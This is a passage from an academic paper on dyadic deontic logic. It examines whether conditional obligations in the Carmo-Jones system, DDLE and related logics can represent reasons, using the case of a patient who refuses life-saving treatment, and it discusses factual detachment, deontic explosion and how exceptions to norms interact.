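- **5(b)** If Y ∩ X = Z ∩ X, then Y ∈ ob(X) if and only if Z ∈ ob(X). Only the part of a proposition that lies inside the context matters. In the context W, for instance, T is obligatory if and only if W ∧ T is.
- **5(c)** If β is a non-empty collection of propositions in ob(X), and some world in X belongs to all of them, then their intersection ⋂β is in ob(X). Obligations in the same context combine, provided that one can fulfil them all together.
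- **5(d)** If Y ⊆ X, Y ∈ ob(X) and X ⊆ Z, then (Z \ X) ∪ Y ∈ ob(Z). If something is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either the narrower context does not hold or the obligation is fulfilled.
- **5(e)** If Y ⊆ X, Z ∈ ob(X) and Y ∩ Z ≠ ∅, then Z ∈ ob(Y). What is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in every narrower context where it is still possible.

Three kinds of obligation have truth conditions in terms of ob:

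O(B/A) is true if and only if ‖B‖ ∈ ob(‖A‖).

OₐB is true at s if and only if ‖B‖ ∈ ob(av(s)) and B is false somewhere in av(s).

OₚB is true at s if and only if ‖B‖ ∈ ob(pv(s)) and B is false somewhere in pv(s).

OₐB expresses an actual obligation, which concerns what one can still do, and OₚB a primary obligation, which can outlast the opportunity to fulfil it.

### Deriving the obligation to treat

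The law of factual detachment in this logic has three provisos:

O(B/A) ∧ □ₐA ∧ ◇ₐB ∧ ◇ₐ¬B → OₐB

Suppose it is fixed that the treatment would save the patient's life, but still open whether they get it. We can then derive OₐT at a world s as follows.

1. ‖T‖ ∈ ob(‖W‖), by the premise O(T/W).
2. av(s) ⊆ ‖W‖, by the premise □ₐW.
3. av(s) ∩ ‖T‖ ≠ ∅, by the premise ◇ₐT.
4. ‖T‖ ∈ ob(av(s)), by 5(e), with ‖W‖ as the wider context and av(s) as the narrower one.
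5. T is false somewhere in av(s), by the premise ◇ₐ¬T.
6. OₐT is true at s, by steps 4 and 5 and the truth condition for Oₐ.

Step 4 is the crucial step. The two provisos about possibility ensure that there is still a choice to make. If the hospital has run out of the drug, ◇ₐT is false and there is no actual obligation to give it. The primary obligation OₚT can still be true if treatment was once possible, and it means that the patient should have had the treatment. If the nurse has already given the drug, ◇ₐ¬T is false and the obligation has lapsed.

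To model all this with the same four worlds, let world 4, where the patient needs the treatment and does not get it, be the only forbidden world. A proposition Y is obligatory in a context X if Y is true in at least one world in X and in every world in X except possibly world 4. This function satisfies all five conditions and makes O(T/W) true. If av(s) contains just worlds 3 and 4, OₐT is also true.

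Now let s be world 3 and let av(s) contain worlds 1, 3 and 4. W is true at s but not fixed there, perhaps because the illness might still clear up by itself. OₐT is now false, because T is false at world 1, which is not forbidden. Instead we get Oₐ(W → T), an actual obligation to see to it that the patient is treated if the treatment is needed. Benzmüller and colleagues list the general form of this inference among the results in their Isabelle file. So even here, detachment requires W to be fixed as well as true.

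W's being fixed does not imply that W is true, either. The Isabelle version requires only that av(s) be non-empty, so s need not be one of its own actual versions, and the file records that a countermodel to □ₐA → A exists. We could therefore derive OₐT at a world where the treatment is useless. To make the fact itself support the obligation, we can add W as a separate premise or require that s belong to av(s).

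Farjami and colleagues define factual detachment for their test cases with the conclusion O(T/⊤), not OₐT. When W is a fact about one world, that form is invalid in Carmo and Jones's logic too. In the model with one forbidden world, O(T/⊤) is false because T is false at world 1. The truth of O(T/⊤) never varies from world to world, so it cannot depend on a fact that does. Only Oₐ and Oₚ can express an obligation that arises from this patient's condition.

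### Which conditions, and what else follows from them

Carmo and Jones changed their conditions over the years, partly in response to Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen. In the 1997 version of the logic, 5(c) combined any two obligations in the same context, even if one could not fulfil both. Kjos-Hanssen (1996), in *Models of the Chisholm set*, a student paper on their system, gave a counterexample showing that 5(e) could conflict with the other conditions. In 2002 Carmo and Jones replied that 5(c) should apply only to obligations that one can fulfil together. Their 2013 paper extended this weaker condition to infinite collections, the form used in the Isabelle file. According to Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Deontic*, the 2022 revision kept this condition, and by then the list ran to 5(g).

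Benzmüller and colleagues also changed where detachment comes from. Carmo and Jones's truth condition for O(T/W) requires T to be obligatory in *every* subcontext of W where T is possible, so detachment is part of the operator's meaning. Benzmüller and colleagues require only that T be obligatory in the context W itself. The two versions are equivalent as long as 5(e) holds, but deleting only 5(e) from the Isabelle file leaves step 4 of the derivation unjustified.

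There is good reason to want to change 5(e), because Kjos-Hanssen (2017) proves in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* that 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) together have an absurd consequence. All three conditions are in the Isabelle file. Suppose that P, the nurse arriving on time, is obligatory, and that P and T are unrelated, so that all four combinations of their truth values occur.

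1. P is obligatory in the context of all worlds, by assumption.
2. P is obligatory in the context P ∨ ¬T, by 5(e).
3. P ∨ T is obligatory in the context of all worlds, by 5(d). The worlds outside P ∨ ¬T are those where the nurse is late and the patient gets the treatment, and adding them to the P-worlds gives P ∨ T.
4. P ∨ T is obligatory in the context ¬P, by 5(e).
5. T is obligatory in the context ¬P, by 5(b), because P ∨ T and T are true at the same ¬P-worlds.

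So if the nurse is late, the patient ought to get the treatment. The same argument with ¬T in place of T shows that if the nurse is late, the patient ought not to get it. Once the lateness is fixed and the treatment is still open, the law of detachment gives both OₐT and Oₐ¬T. We have derived an obligation to treat without mentioning that the treatment would save the patient's life.

With the 1997 version of 5(c), OₐT and Oₐ¬T would combine into an impossible obligation, which 5(a) forbids, so the assumptions about the nurse would be inconsistent. This is why the 1997 version has so few models. Kjos-Hanssen's 2026 paper, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean, shows that in a finite model of that version either there are no obligations, or only what is already true throughout a context is obligatory in it, or there is exactly one forbidden world, as in the model above. With the weaker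 5(c), the two obligations do not formally contradict each other, so a consistency check will not reveal the problem. The proof that Farjami and colleagues describe for the feverish patient does not use this derivation, but any prover with the same axioms and a norm that someone has irrevocably broken can use it.

The trouble can also arise through 5(f), under which something obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in their union. The 2026 paper has another example, about exam grades, that uses this principle. Suppose that given an A or a B, the grade ought to be an A, and given a C or a D, it ought to be a C. By 5(b), "A or C" is obligatory in both contexts, and by 5(f) it is obligatory given any grade from A to D. Now rule out the A. By 5(e), "A or C" is still obligatory, so by 5(b) the grade ought to be a C, even though a B is available.

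In the 2017 paper, Kjos-Hanssen suggests that 5(d) and 5(e) belong to two different conceptions of obligation. One repair uses a function F that picks out the ideal worlds in each context. A proposition is obligatory in a context if it is true at all of that context's ideal worlds. The repair replaces 5(e) with the weaker condition that if the context narrows and some of the ideal worlds remain, those are the ideal worlds of the new context.

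With this repair, O(T/W) still yields OₐT when W is fixed, but only if at least one of the ideal W-worlds is still open, and not merely if someone can still give the treatment. Suppose the patient consents in all the ideal W-worlds. Once the refusal is fixed, none of those worlds is open, and OₐT no longer follows from O(T/W). This seems an improvement, because a refusal should be able to affect whether treatment is obligatory. But the repair blocks the inference for the delirious patient as well as for the competent one, so we would need a more specific norm, such as O(T/W ∧ R ∧ I), to conclude that the delirious patient ought to be treated.

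### Detachment as an axiom

Engesser and Ciabattoni take a simpler approach in their Lightweight Deontic Logic. They distinguish explicit conditional norms, which the designer of a system writes down, from the unconditional obligations that these norms give rise to. If we write the explicit norm in bold, the central axiom is

**O**(T|W) ∧ W → OT

Here, detaching OT from the explicit norm requires only that W be true, not that it be fixed. Unlike W → OT, the explicit norm is not automatically true when W is false, and it does not entail **O**(T|W ∧ R). The logic uses no worlds or rankings, because it treats each explicit norm as an atom whose truth value we can choose freely, as long as the detachment axiom comes out true. The drawback is that norms have almost no logic of their own. **O**(T|W ∧ R) does not even entail **O**(T|R ∧ W), although both let us detach OT in the same circumstances.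 The content of an obligation also has to be atomic, so we cannot write an obligation to do one thing or another.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that reasoning in this logic amounts to classical propositional reasoning with all instances of the detachment axioms, for obligations and for prohibitions, as extra premises. So, for detachment alone, **O**(T|W) behaves much like the constant Q, "the life-saving benefit is a reason to treat", together with the bridge axiom (Q ∧ W) → OT. But the detachment axioms are part of the logic and cover every norm, whereas someone has to write a bridge axiom for each constant like Q.

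### Pro tanto or final

The formula OₐT does not show whether the obligation is pro tanto or all-things-considered. Suppose the patient has no fever and competently refuses treatment. If it is fixed that the treatment would save their life but still open whether they get it, the same six-step derivation yields OₐT, because none of its premises contains R or I. Condition 5(e) even yields O(T/W ∧ R), as long as it is possible to treat a patient who refuses.

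If OₐT means only that something counts in favour of treating, this result is correct but gives no verdict. If OₐT is the verdict, the competent refusal has made no difference, and anyone who thinks it should have must reject O(T/W) as false. Farjami and colleagues need both readings. They use a conditional norm to translate "the life-saving benefit is a reason to treat", a claim about a pro tanto reason, and they use the obligation they detach to establish "you ought to give this treatment", a verdict about the case as a whole. The subscript in OₐT does not help, since it indicates which options are still open, regardless of the reasons for or against them.

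The obligations of Lightweight Deontic Logic are easier to read as pro tanto, because the logic allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. To reach a verdict, Engesser and Ciabattoni therefore give the norms weights and choose the decision that minimises the total weight of the violations, a calculation that takes place outside the logic. Distinguishing pro tanto from final obligations inside the logic would require a separate operator for each, and another bridge axiom to specify when a pro tanto obligation gives rise to a final one.

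## Where a conditional obligation and a reason come apart

If O(T/W) means that the life-saving benefit is a reason to treat, then O(A/F) should mean that F is a reason for A, for any A and F. But many true formulas of this form are not believable as claims about reasons.

### Facts that become reasons too easily

In DDLE, O(A/A) is true for every A, because the best A-worlds are all A-worlds. So O(R/R) is true, and the patient's refusal would be a reason for the patient to refuse. A murder would likewise be a reason for itself. Ciabattoni and colleagues note that logicians have debated O(A/A) a good deal, and cite Prakken and Sergot for a defence. The principle is absurd as a claim about reasons but harmless as a claim about a ranking, where it means only that the patient refuses in the best of the worlds where the patient refuses.

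Broome finds a similar triviality in Nagel's definition of a reason. Suppose a feature of an act is a reason to do it whenever "if the act has this feature, there is reason to do it" is true in the ordinary sense of "if". Then the feature of being an act there is reason to do would itself be a reason to do it. Broome concludes that the conditional must be explanatory, meaning that the feature *makes it the case* that there is reason to do the act.

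DDLE has its own version of this problem. O(T/OT) is valid in it, so the verdict that one ought to treat would be a reason to treat. The formula is valid because OT is true either at every world or at none. If OT is true at every world, the best OT-worlds are the best of all worlds, and T is true there. If OT is true at none, there are no best OT-worlds, and O(T/OT) holds vacuously.

Equivalent conditions cause more trouble. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller 2023) lists an axiom for DDLE that lets us replace a condition with any other that is true at the same worlds. W is logically equivalent to "W, and the patient either has a sister or does not", so this longer statement would also be a reason to treat, although whether the patient has a sister is irrelevant to treatment.

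This problem is much worse for settled facts. Suppose that W and "the hospital has four floors" are both true at every world in the model. They are then true at the same worlds, so O(T/W) implies that the hospital's having four floors is a reason to treat. We could detach OT from O(T/W) in DDLE because W was settled. So whenever we can use W to detach OT, every other settled fact is as good a reason to treat as W is.

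Carmo and Jones's logic, DDL_CJ, avoids the problem with the four floors if W is fixed as true only in the actual versions of the world, because W can then be false at other worlds and the number of floors can differ there. The problem returns if W is fixed as true at every world. Either way, logically equivalent sentences are interchangeable in DDL_CJ, because the function ob applies to sets of worlds and equivalent sentences pick out the same set.

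### Acts that become supported too easily

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that in standard deontic logic, if one ought to post a letter, then one ought to post it or burn it. The conditional version of this inference holds in DDLE. If I post the letter in all the best worlds where I promised to, then in all of them I post it or burn it, so my promise would be a reason to post it or burn it. The conditional version also holds in DDL_CJ, where it generalises the first three steps of the argument about the late nurse.

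In DDL_CJ, this closure under consequence also brings back a form of O(A/A), even though O(A/A) itself is not valid there. Suppose O(T/W) is true. Condition 5(b) then makes W ∧ T obligatory in the context W, and by closure W is obligatory in that context too. So if the life-saving benefit is a reason for anything, it is a reason for itself.

Closure arguably holds for reasons. Nair accepts that it does, and anyone who posts the letter does post it or burn it. Still, "a reason to post it or burn it" suggests that burning it would be one way of acting on the reason.

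Sometimes we do want to infer a reason for each option from a reason to take one of them. Suppose the treatment comes as a tablet or an injection and either would save the patient. Then W is a reason to give one or the other, and it also seems to count in favour of giving the tablet, though not over the injection. DDLE does not derive "given W, the tablet is obligatory" from "given W, the tablet or the injection is obligatory", which is correct for obligations because the nurse may choose. But if we add a separate conditional obligation for each, DDLE combines them into an obligation to give both, which might be an overdose.

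A general rule that a reason for "A or B" is a reason for A and a reason for B would be even worse. My promise to post the letter would be a reason to post it or burn it, and therefore a reason to burn it. We could say instead that W supports each way of treating the patient but makes only treatment of some kind obligatory. That requires separate formulas for support and obligation, but O(A/F) has to express both.

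### Reasons and their surroundings

Let D stand for "it is Tuesday". The life-saving benefit is still a reason to treat on a Tuesday, so we might write O(T/W ∧ D). But if the condition is the reason, the formula means that the benefit and the day of the week together are a reason to treat, which is at best misleading.

O(T/W ∧ D) does not follow from O(T/W) in DDLE, so we need a further premise even for the harmless claim. Parent and Benzmüller describe a stronger system, G, in which it does follow if D is permitted given W, meaning that it is Tuesday in at least one of the best W-worlds. In DDL_CJ, condition 5(e) requires only that it be possible to treat such a patient on a Tuesday. We cannot derive the harmless claim in either logic without also making the day part of a reason.

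Other facts are relevant without being reasons. A promise may give no reason to act if it was coerced, so the absence of coercion matters, although it does not itself count in favour of anything. Jonathan Dancy calls such a fact an *enabler*. Similarly, the patient's competence (¬I) would enable their refusal (R) to count against treatment (T). A natural translation is O(¬T/R ∧ ¬I), but this formula does not distinguish the reason, R, from the enabler, ¬I. In both DDLE and DDL_CJ, it also implies O(R → ¬T/¬I). On the reading we are testing, the patient's competence would then be a reason for it to be the case that they go untreated if they refuse.

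The enabler has to go into the condition, alongside the reason. Suppose we instead put it outside the operator and write ¬I → O(¬T/R). In both logics, O(¬T/R) has the same truth value at every world. So if this conditional holds at every world and the patient is competent at one of them, O(¬T/R) is true at all of them, including those where the patient is delirious.

### Weights, names and owners

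Suppose the treatment would also clear up a mild rash, and let S stand for the sentence "The treatment would clear up the rash." O(T/W) and O(T/S) have the same form, so they do not show that saving the patient's life is the weightier reason. The ranking in DDLE does not help, because it compares worlds rather than facts. It can place the world where the patient is treated despite the sting of the needle above the one where they die, but it does not show which fact outweighed which.

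The formula also contains no name for the reason, and once we have detached OT, W does not appear in the result. In higher-order logic we can quantify over propositions, so we might write "there is a reason to treat" as ∃p (p ∧ O(T/p)). In DDLE this is true whenever the patient gets the treatment, since p can be T itself. This definition therefore implies that even someone who gave the drug by mistake had a reason to give it.

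A conditional obligation also doesn't specify who has the reason. Broome regards reasons and oughts as belonging to people, and imagines a litter-collecting contest in which Alf ought to beat Beth, while Beth ought not to let Alf beat her. If we write both claims with KD's single operator O, they contradict each other. Similarly, the patient's condition gives the doctor a reason to administer the drug, but hardly gives one to a visitor passing the bed.

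### The effect of a reason

A defender of conditional norms can reply that O(T/W) states the effect of a reason, that treatment is obligatory given the life-saving benefit, and was never meant to define "reason". On this view, every reason is translated as a conditional obligation, but not every conditional obligation is interpreted as a reason. O(R/R) and the formula about posting or burning the letter are by-products, like the many useless theorems of arithmetic.

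Farjami and colleagues can accept much of this, since they acknowledge that none of their four logics has a primitive operator for reasons. They say the language model's use of the dyadic operator pushes the logic "beyond its preferred interpretative domain".

I think this is the best defence of the encoding. It deals with self-support, closure, equivalents and irrelevant additions, provided that nobody reads the derived formulas as reasons. But it does not give a reason a weight, a name or an owner, or distinguish a reason from an enabler. It also makes the link between reasons and obligations less internal than it looked, because the translator now applies the rule "if F is a reason for A, write O(A/F)" as a bridge principle before the proof begins, where no prover can check it. The rule is also false if the reason is only pro tanto and O expresses final verdicts.

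### Derivative and non-derivative reasons

Another response is to give reasons their own logic. Closure then needs care, because Nair shows that it can cause problems when combined with another plausible principle: if there is a reason to do one thing and a reason to do another, and one can do both, then there is a reason to do both.

Suppose there is a reason to meet Sam for a drink and a reason not to. By closure, there is a reason to meet Sam or torture a kitten. One can do this without meeting Sam, so by the second principle there is a reason to do it and not meet Sam. Doing both requires torturing a kitten, so by closure there is a reason to torture one. The same argument works for any act one can perform, so a single conflict would generate a reason for every such act.

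We can't simply discard the second principle. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or do public service, and his religion forbids him to fight. So he seems to have a reason to do public service, and the obvious derivation combines his two reasons and then applies closure. Nair therefore keeps closure and replaces the principle about combining reasons by distinguishing derivative from non-derivative reasons. If only non-derivative reasons combine, Smith's two reasons still combine, since they come directly from the law and his religion. The reason to meet Sam or torture a kitten is derivative, so it can't combine with the reason not to meet Sam.

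Giordani's *Reason-based Deontic Logic* builds such a distinction into the semantics. Its models contain a list of sets of worlds, as in neighbourhood semantics, rather than a ranking of worlds. "There is a basic reason to treat" is true if and only if ‖T‖ is on the list. A second list adds the results of combining compatible reasons, and there is a derivative reason for anything that follows from an item on this second list.

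| | Extends to consequences | Combines when compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reasons | no | no |
| Combined reasons | no | yes |
| Derivative reasons | yes | no |
| Obligations | yes | yes |

To get from reasons to a final obligation, the agent selects the strong reasons from the second list. An act is obligatory if every strong reason can be strengthened into a strong reason for that act. This means that every selected set of worlds must have a selected subset in which the agent performs the act in every world.

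In Giordani's example, Alice has made equally important promises to dine with Bob and with Carl but would rather not dine with them together. If she selects all her reasons, she ought to dine with at least one of them, but not with either in particular. She dines with at least one of them at every world in Giordani's model, so doing so would be obligatory whatever she had promised. But the result still holds if we add a world where she eats alone and generate the combined reasons from the same three basic ones. If she prefers Bob's company and selects her reasons accordingly, she ought to dine with him.

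For the feverish patient, ‖T‖ and ‖¬T‖ can both be on the list of basic reasons. There need not be a basic reason for the disjunction "treat the patient or smother them", so closure causes no problem at this level. If only the reason to treat survives selection, treatment is obligatory. But the logic does not specify how the agent should weigh the reasons. It still allows substitution of equivalents, and it implies that there is a basic reason for whatever is settled, which Giordani interprets as a reason to take it into account.

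A more serious problem for our purposes is that "there is a basic reason to treat" does not specify the reason. The formula would be the same if the doctor's only reason were a bribe. Because the formula has no place for the reason, it has no place for the reason's enabler either. Nair also concentrates on what there is reason to do, but mentions that his formal model can be generalised to identify the reasons. The reason for doing two things together is then the conjunction of the reasons for doing each.

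### Reasons as terms

Justification logic does name the reason. Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues (2023), in *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic*, write t:A for "A is obligatory because of reason t". If w names the life-saving benefit, w:T links it to the treatment. Reasons can be joined by an operation that mimics modus ponens:

s:(A → B) → (t:A → (s·t):B)

Let t be my promise to post the letter. To derive a reason to post it or burn it, we need a reason s for the logical truth that if I post it, I post it or burn it. The user of the logic chooses which logical axioms have reasons by listing them in a constant specification. The derivation fails if this list does not supply a suitable s. Otherwise, it produces the reason s·t, which is distinct from my promise t.

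A reason for A also need not be a reason for B, even when A and B are equivalent. Faroldi and colleagues allow for this by letting a reason pick out impossible worlds, where equivalent sentences can differ in truth value. Logicians call distinctions between equivalent sentences *hyperintensional*.

The notation can also represent enablers separately. We can write ¬I → r:¬T, where r names the refusal, to say that if the patient is competent, the refusal makes withholding treatment obligatory. The competence condition can be placed outside r:¬T because, unlike the dyadic formula O(¬T/R), r:¬T can be true at some worlds and false at others.

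Conflicts between reasons are harder to handle. Faroldi and colleagues consider an axiom under which no single reason supports both A and ¬A. This axiom also rules out having w:T and r:¬T together, even though w and r are different reasons, because the usual language has an operation +, and s + t supports whatever either s or t supports. So w + r would support both T and ¬T. They show that the conflict is consistent if we remove +. But we then have no term for the two reasons taken together, which would have been useful for weighing them.

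These reasons have no weights, although Faroldi and colleagues suggest that a priority order among them could help resolve conflicts. The formula r:¬T also doesn't contain the sentence R, so we still need a premise connecting the name r with the fact that the patient refuses, just as we needed Obtains(r) ↔ R when reasons were arguments of a predicate. Justification logic therefore seems to me closer to the predicate encoding than to conditional norms, though it also includes some laws for combining reasons.

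### Obligations that no reason explains

Giordani grounds obligations in reasons, and for Faroldi and colleagues every obligation has a source. Broome objects to the idea that what one ought to do always depends on a balance of pro tanto reasons. Some philosophers think the rule against having contradictory beliefs is absolute, so that you ought not to have them even if having them would do great good. Broome calls the rule a *pro toto* reason, one that explains the ought by itself, without any weighing. Even if you also have most reason to avoid the contradiction, that seems true only *because* you ought to avoid it, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

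In another kind of theory, you ought to choose the best available alternative. Such a theory involves weighing goods and need not mention reasons, although you can call whatever makes an alternative good a reason to choose it. Broome therefore treats ought as more basic than reasons, and defines a pro tanto reason by its role in one kind of explanation of what you ought to do. He compares this with mechanics, where forces are defined by their role in explaining how bodies accelerate.

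If Broome is right, conditional obligations have an advantage as long as we do not call them reasons. The truth condition for O(T/W) in DDLE refers only to the best worlds, so someone who explains obligations entirely by the goodness of outcomes can accept it. Reading O(A/F) as "F is a reason for A" also fails for absolute rules. Their condition in DDLE is a tautology, so the reason to avoid contradictory beliefs would be that it is either raining or not raining.

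## Conflicting reasons in each encoding

Suppose the patient has refused the treatment and nobody has yet checked whether they are competent. W and R are both true, and I may be true or false. There is a reason to treat and a reason not to, and we can't tell which prevails until we know more about the patient or about how the two reasons compare. A good formalisation would record both reasons without letting their conflict affect unrelated questions, such as whether somebody ought to repaint the ward.

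### First-order logic and KD

In first-order logic, the simplest bridge axiom lets us derive Ought(t) from the life-saving benefit. The consequence of the refusal depends on the matching axiom for reasons against an act. If a reason against an act makes it false that one ought to do it, we get ¬Ought(t) and a contradiction. If it makes the act forbidden, we get Forbidden(t), which is consistent with Ought(t) because no axiom yet connects the two predicates. We then get a contradiction, from which every sentence follows, only if we add the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

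The more careful bridge axioms avoid the contradiction because they yield no obligation here. The no-opposition axiom does not apply because the refusal opposes the benefit, and the outweighing axiom does not apply without a premise that the benefit outweighs the refusal. This seems the right result while we know so little. The theory still contains Reason(w, t) and ReasonAgainst(r, t), so a reader can see that the reasons conflict and that information is not merely missing.

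In KD, writing the reasons as W → OT and R → O¬T gives OT and O¬T when W and R are both true, and these contradict each other by axiom D. Deleting D gives the logic K, in which OT and O¬T can both be true, but only at a world from which no world is acceptable, since an acceptable world would have to make T both true and false. If there are no acceptable worlds, every proposition is true at all of them, so everything is obligatory. In K, therefore, OT and O¬T together entail OU for any U. Logicians call this *deontic explosion*. Unlike a contradiction, OT and O¬T do not entail every factual claim in K, but they make it impossible to distinguish what one ought to do from what one need not do.

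The other translation, O(W → T) and O(R → ¬T), is consistent with W and R in KD. But W and R cannot both be true at any acceptable world, because T would then be both true and false there. The formulas therefore entail O¬(W ∧ R), that it ought not to be the case that a patient refuses a treatment that would save their life, and they do not determine what ought to be done when a patient does refuse. If the user enters W and R as true at every world, OT and O¬T follow and the contradiction returns.

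When each reason is encoded as a propositional constant, KD yields neither a contradiction nor a verdict. This does not show that the encoding handles conflicts well, because it would yield no verdict for a consenting patient either.

### Two norms in DDLE

In DDLE, the norms O(T/W) and O(¬T/R) are consistent, and four worlds are enough to show what they leave undecided.

| World | W: would the treatment save the patient's life? | R: does the patient refuse? | T: does the patient get it? |
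|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Let worlds 1 and 2 be better than worlds 3 and 4. The best W-world is world 1, where T is true, and the best R-world is world 2, where T is false, so both norms are true. What ought to happen when W and R are both true depends on how world 3 compares with world 4, which the norms don't constrain. If world 3 is better, O(T/W ∧ R) is true. If world 4 is better, O(¬T/W ∧ R) is true. If neither is better, neither formula is true. A prover therefore can't derive either formula from the two norms.

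These results are what we wanted, but the norms also imply that W and R ought never to be true together. Suppose they were both true in one of the best of all worlds. That world would be one of the best W-worlds, so T would be true there, and one of the best R-worlds, so T would be false there. Hence no such world exists, and O¬(W ∧ R) follows, as it did in KD. Perhaps, ideally, nobody would refuse a treatment that would save their life, but the argument works for any two opposing reasons. If fine weather is a reason to walk to work and a heavy bag is a reason not to, the norms imply that the weather ought never to be fine when one's bag is heavy.

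Entering W and R as true at every world is worse. The best W-worlds and the best R-worlds are then the same, so OT and O¬T are both true, which is possible only if there are no best worlds. DDLE allows this because its ranking can be any relation, even one on which two worlds are each better than the other. Everything is then obligatory, as in K, and a consistency check would not detect the problem.

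### Explosion in DDL_CJ

Suppose that, in Carmo and Jones's logic, W and R are both fixed but it is still open whether the patient gets the treatment. Factual detachment then gives OₐT from O(T/W) and Oₐ¬T from O(¬T/R). A user who enters the facts this way in Farjami and colleagues' DDL_CJ translation can therefore derive both the intended verdict and its opposite.

Under the weaker 5(c) in Benzmüller and colleagues' version, the two obligations do not contradict each other. We can check this with a model in which a proposition is obligatory in a context whenever it is possible there. This model satisfies all five conditions, 5(a) to 5(e), and makes T and ¬T both obligatory. It also makes everything else that is possible obligatory, which the conditions require whenever T and ¬T are both obligatory.

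Let X be any context in which T and ¬T are both obligatory. Let U be the proposition that somebody repaints the ward, and suppose X contains a world where T and U are both true and another where ¬T and U are both true.

1. T is obligatory in the narrower context where T and U are both true or both false, by 5(e).
2. T ∧ U is obligatory in that narrower context, by 5(b), because T and T ∧ U are true at the same worlds there.
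3. T ∨ U is obligatory in X, by 5(d). The worlds of X outside the narrower context are those where exactly one of T and U is true, and adding them to the worlds where both are true gives the worlds where T ∨ U is true.
4. ¬T ∨ U is obligatory in X, by the same steps with ¬T in place of T.
5. U is obligatory in X, by 5(c), because T ∨ U and ¬T ∨ U are both true exactly where U is true.

The reason to treat the patient and the reason not to therefore together imply that somebody ought to repaint the ward. The same derivation with ¬U in place of U shows that nobody ought to repaint it.

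The derivation of T ∨ U is similar to Kjos-Hanssen's 2017 proof that once an obligation is violated, unrelated acts become obligatory. That proof uses the context where T is true or U is false. If we use this context in step 1, and the corresponding one for ¬T in step 4, U only has to be possible in X, not compatible with both T and ¬T. So a single conflict in a context makes everything possible in that context obligatory.

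This bears on the choice between the two versions of 5(c). Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, imagines that James has proposed to both Alice and Beatrice, that both have accepted, and that he cannot marry them both. Kjos-Hanssen suggests that such cases may lead us to prefer the weak 5(c). But the weak version helps James little if we keep 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e). If he ought to marry Beatrice, he ought not to marry Alice, and the derivation then makes anything he can do obligatory, including marrying neither of them.

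In Carmo and Jones's 2022 system, condition 5(f) gives a shorter proof when U is compatible with both T and ¬T. Where T and U have the same truth value, U is true at the same worlds as T, so U is obligatory there. Where they differ, U is true at the same worlds as ¬T, so U is obligatory there too. Since X is the union of these two contexts, 5(f) makes U obligatory in X. The proof uses only 5(b), 5(e) and 5(f).

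Kjos-Hanssen's exam example, a limited deontic explosion for the 2022 system, uses the same three conditions. It is disturbing in a different way because it contains no conflict. But the grade of C was already obligatory given a C or a D, and the argument only extends this obligation to a context where it does not belong. By contrast, when two obligations conflict, U need not appear in any norm.

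Deleting 5(e) would stop the conflict from spreading. We could then have a model where T and ¬T are the only propositions obligatory in the context of all worlds, and nothing is obligatory in any narrower context. *Canonical models of CJ 2022 axioms*, a set of computer-checked proofs, uses two-world countermodels to show that the remaining conditions do not imply 5(e). But factual detachment also depends on 5(e), so without it we could no longer detach an obligation from a reason.

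Kjos-Hanssen's proposed repair makes a proposition obligatory when it is true at all of a context's ideal worlds. This avoids the explosion by ruling out conflicts, because every possible context has an ideal world and T can't be both true and false there. If the context narrows to W ∧ R, at most one of the two norms can still have an ideal world in it, so at most one obligation carries over. Which one, if either, depends on how the ideal worlds are chosen, much as the verdict in DDLE depends on the comparison between worlds 3 and 4.

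### Exceptions that become forbidden

Now suppose the doctor finds that the patient is delirious. We might add the norm O(T/R ∧ I), that a patient who refuses but is not competent ought to get the treatment. This norm is more specific than O(¬T/R), because every incompetent refusal is a refusal but not every refusal is incompetent, and we want the more specific norm to prevail. According to *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010), any correct logic needs axioms for combining formulas of these two forms.

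DDL_CJ combines a general norm and its exception badly. If it is possible to leave a delirious patient untreated, 5(e) carries the general norm into the context R ∧ I, which gives the obligation not to treat, O(¬T/R ∧ I). The exception conflicts with this obligation without cancelling it, so everything possible becomes obligatory when a patient refuses in delirium.

DDLE does not carry the general norm into the narrower context, so O(¬T/R) and O(T/R ∧ I) are compatible. Together, however, they entail O(¬I/R), meaning that if the patient refuses, they ought to be competent. The general norm makes T false at all the best R-worlds. If I were true at one of them, that world would also be one of the best worlds where R and I are both true, so T would have to be true there. I is therefore false at all the best R-worlds.

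This conclusion sounds almost acceptable because delirium is bad for other reasons, but the same argument applies to an exception that is not bad at all. Suppose the patient, when healthy, signed an instruction asking doctors to ignore any refusal made during an attack of the illness. If we write this exception as a more specific norm, it follows that a patient who refuses ought not to have signed the instruction.

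John Horty objects to the best-worlds truth condition with an example about table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. With f for eating with your fingers and a for being served asparagus, the norms are O¬f and O(f/a). Under the best-worlds truth condition, they entail O¬a, so it would be wrong to be served asparagus merely because asparagus is an exception to a rule. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception" and regards it as a category mistake, comparable to calling the number two blue.

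Horty also asks for some inferences that DDLE does not provide. If O¬f is the only rule, we should be able to infer O(¬f/a), since a child told not to eat with their fingers will assume this includes asparagus until told otherwise. Once we add O(f/a), we should withdraw that conclusion. But a rule that you ought to put your napkin on your lap should still apply when there is asparagus. Similarly, a patient's delirium may cancel the reason against treating them without affecting the doctor's duty to keep their condition confidential. Since new norms sometimes remove old conclusions, no monotonic relation between norms and conclusions can satisfy all these demands.

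### What is ideal and what is normal

Parent keeps the idea of ranking worlds but makes the ranking depend on an explicit list of norms. A specific norm overrides a general one when three conditions hold:

- What the two norms require is incompatible.
- The condition of the specific norm entails the condition of the general one, but not the other way round.
- It is possible to comply with the general norm when the condition of the specific one is true.

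The last condition excludes norms about what to do after a violation. In a well-known example, you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. The norm to kill gently is more specific, but it should not suspend the prohibition on killing. The condition prevents it from overriding the prohibition, because you cannot comply with the prohibition once you kill.

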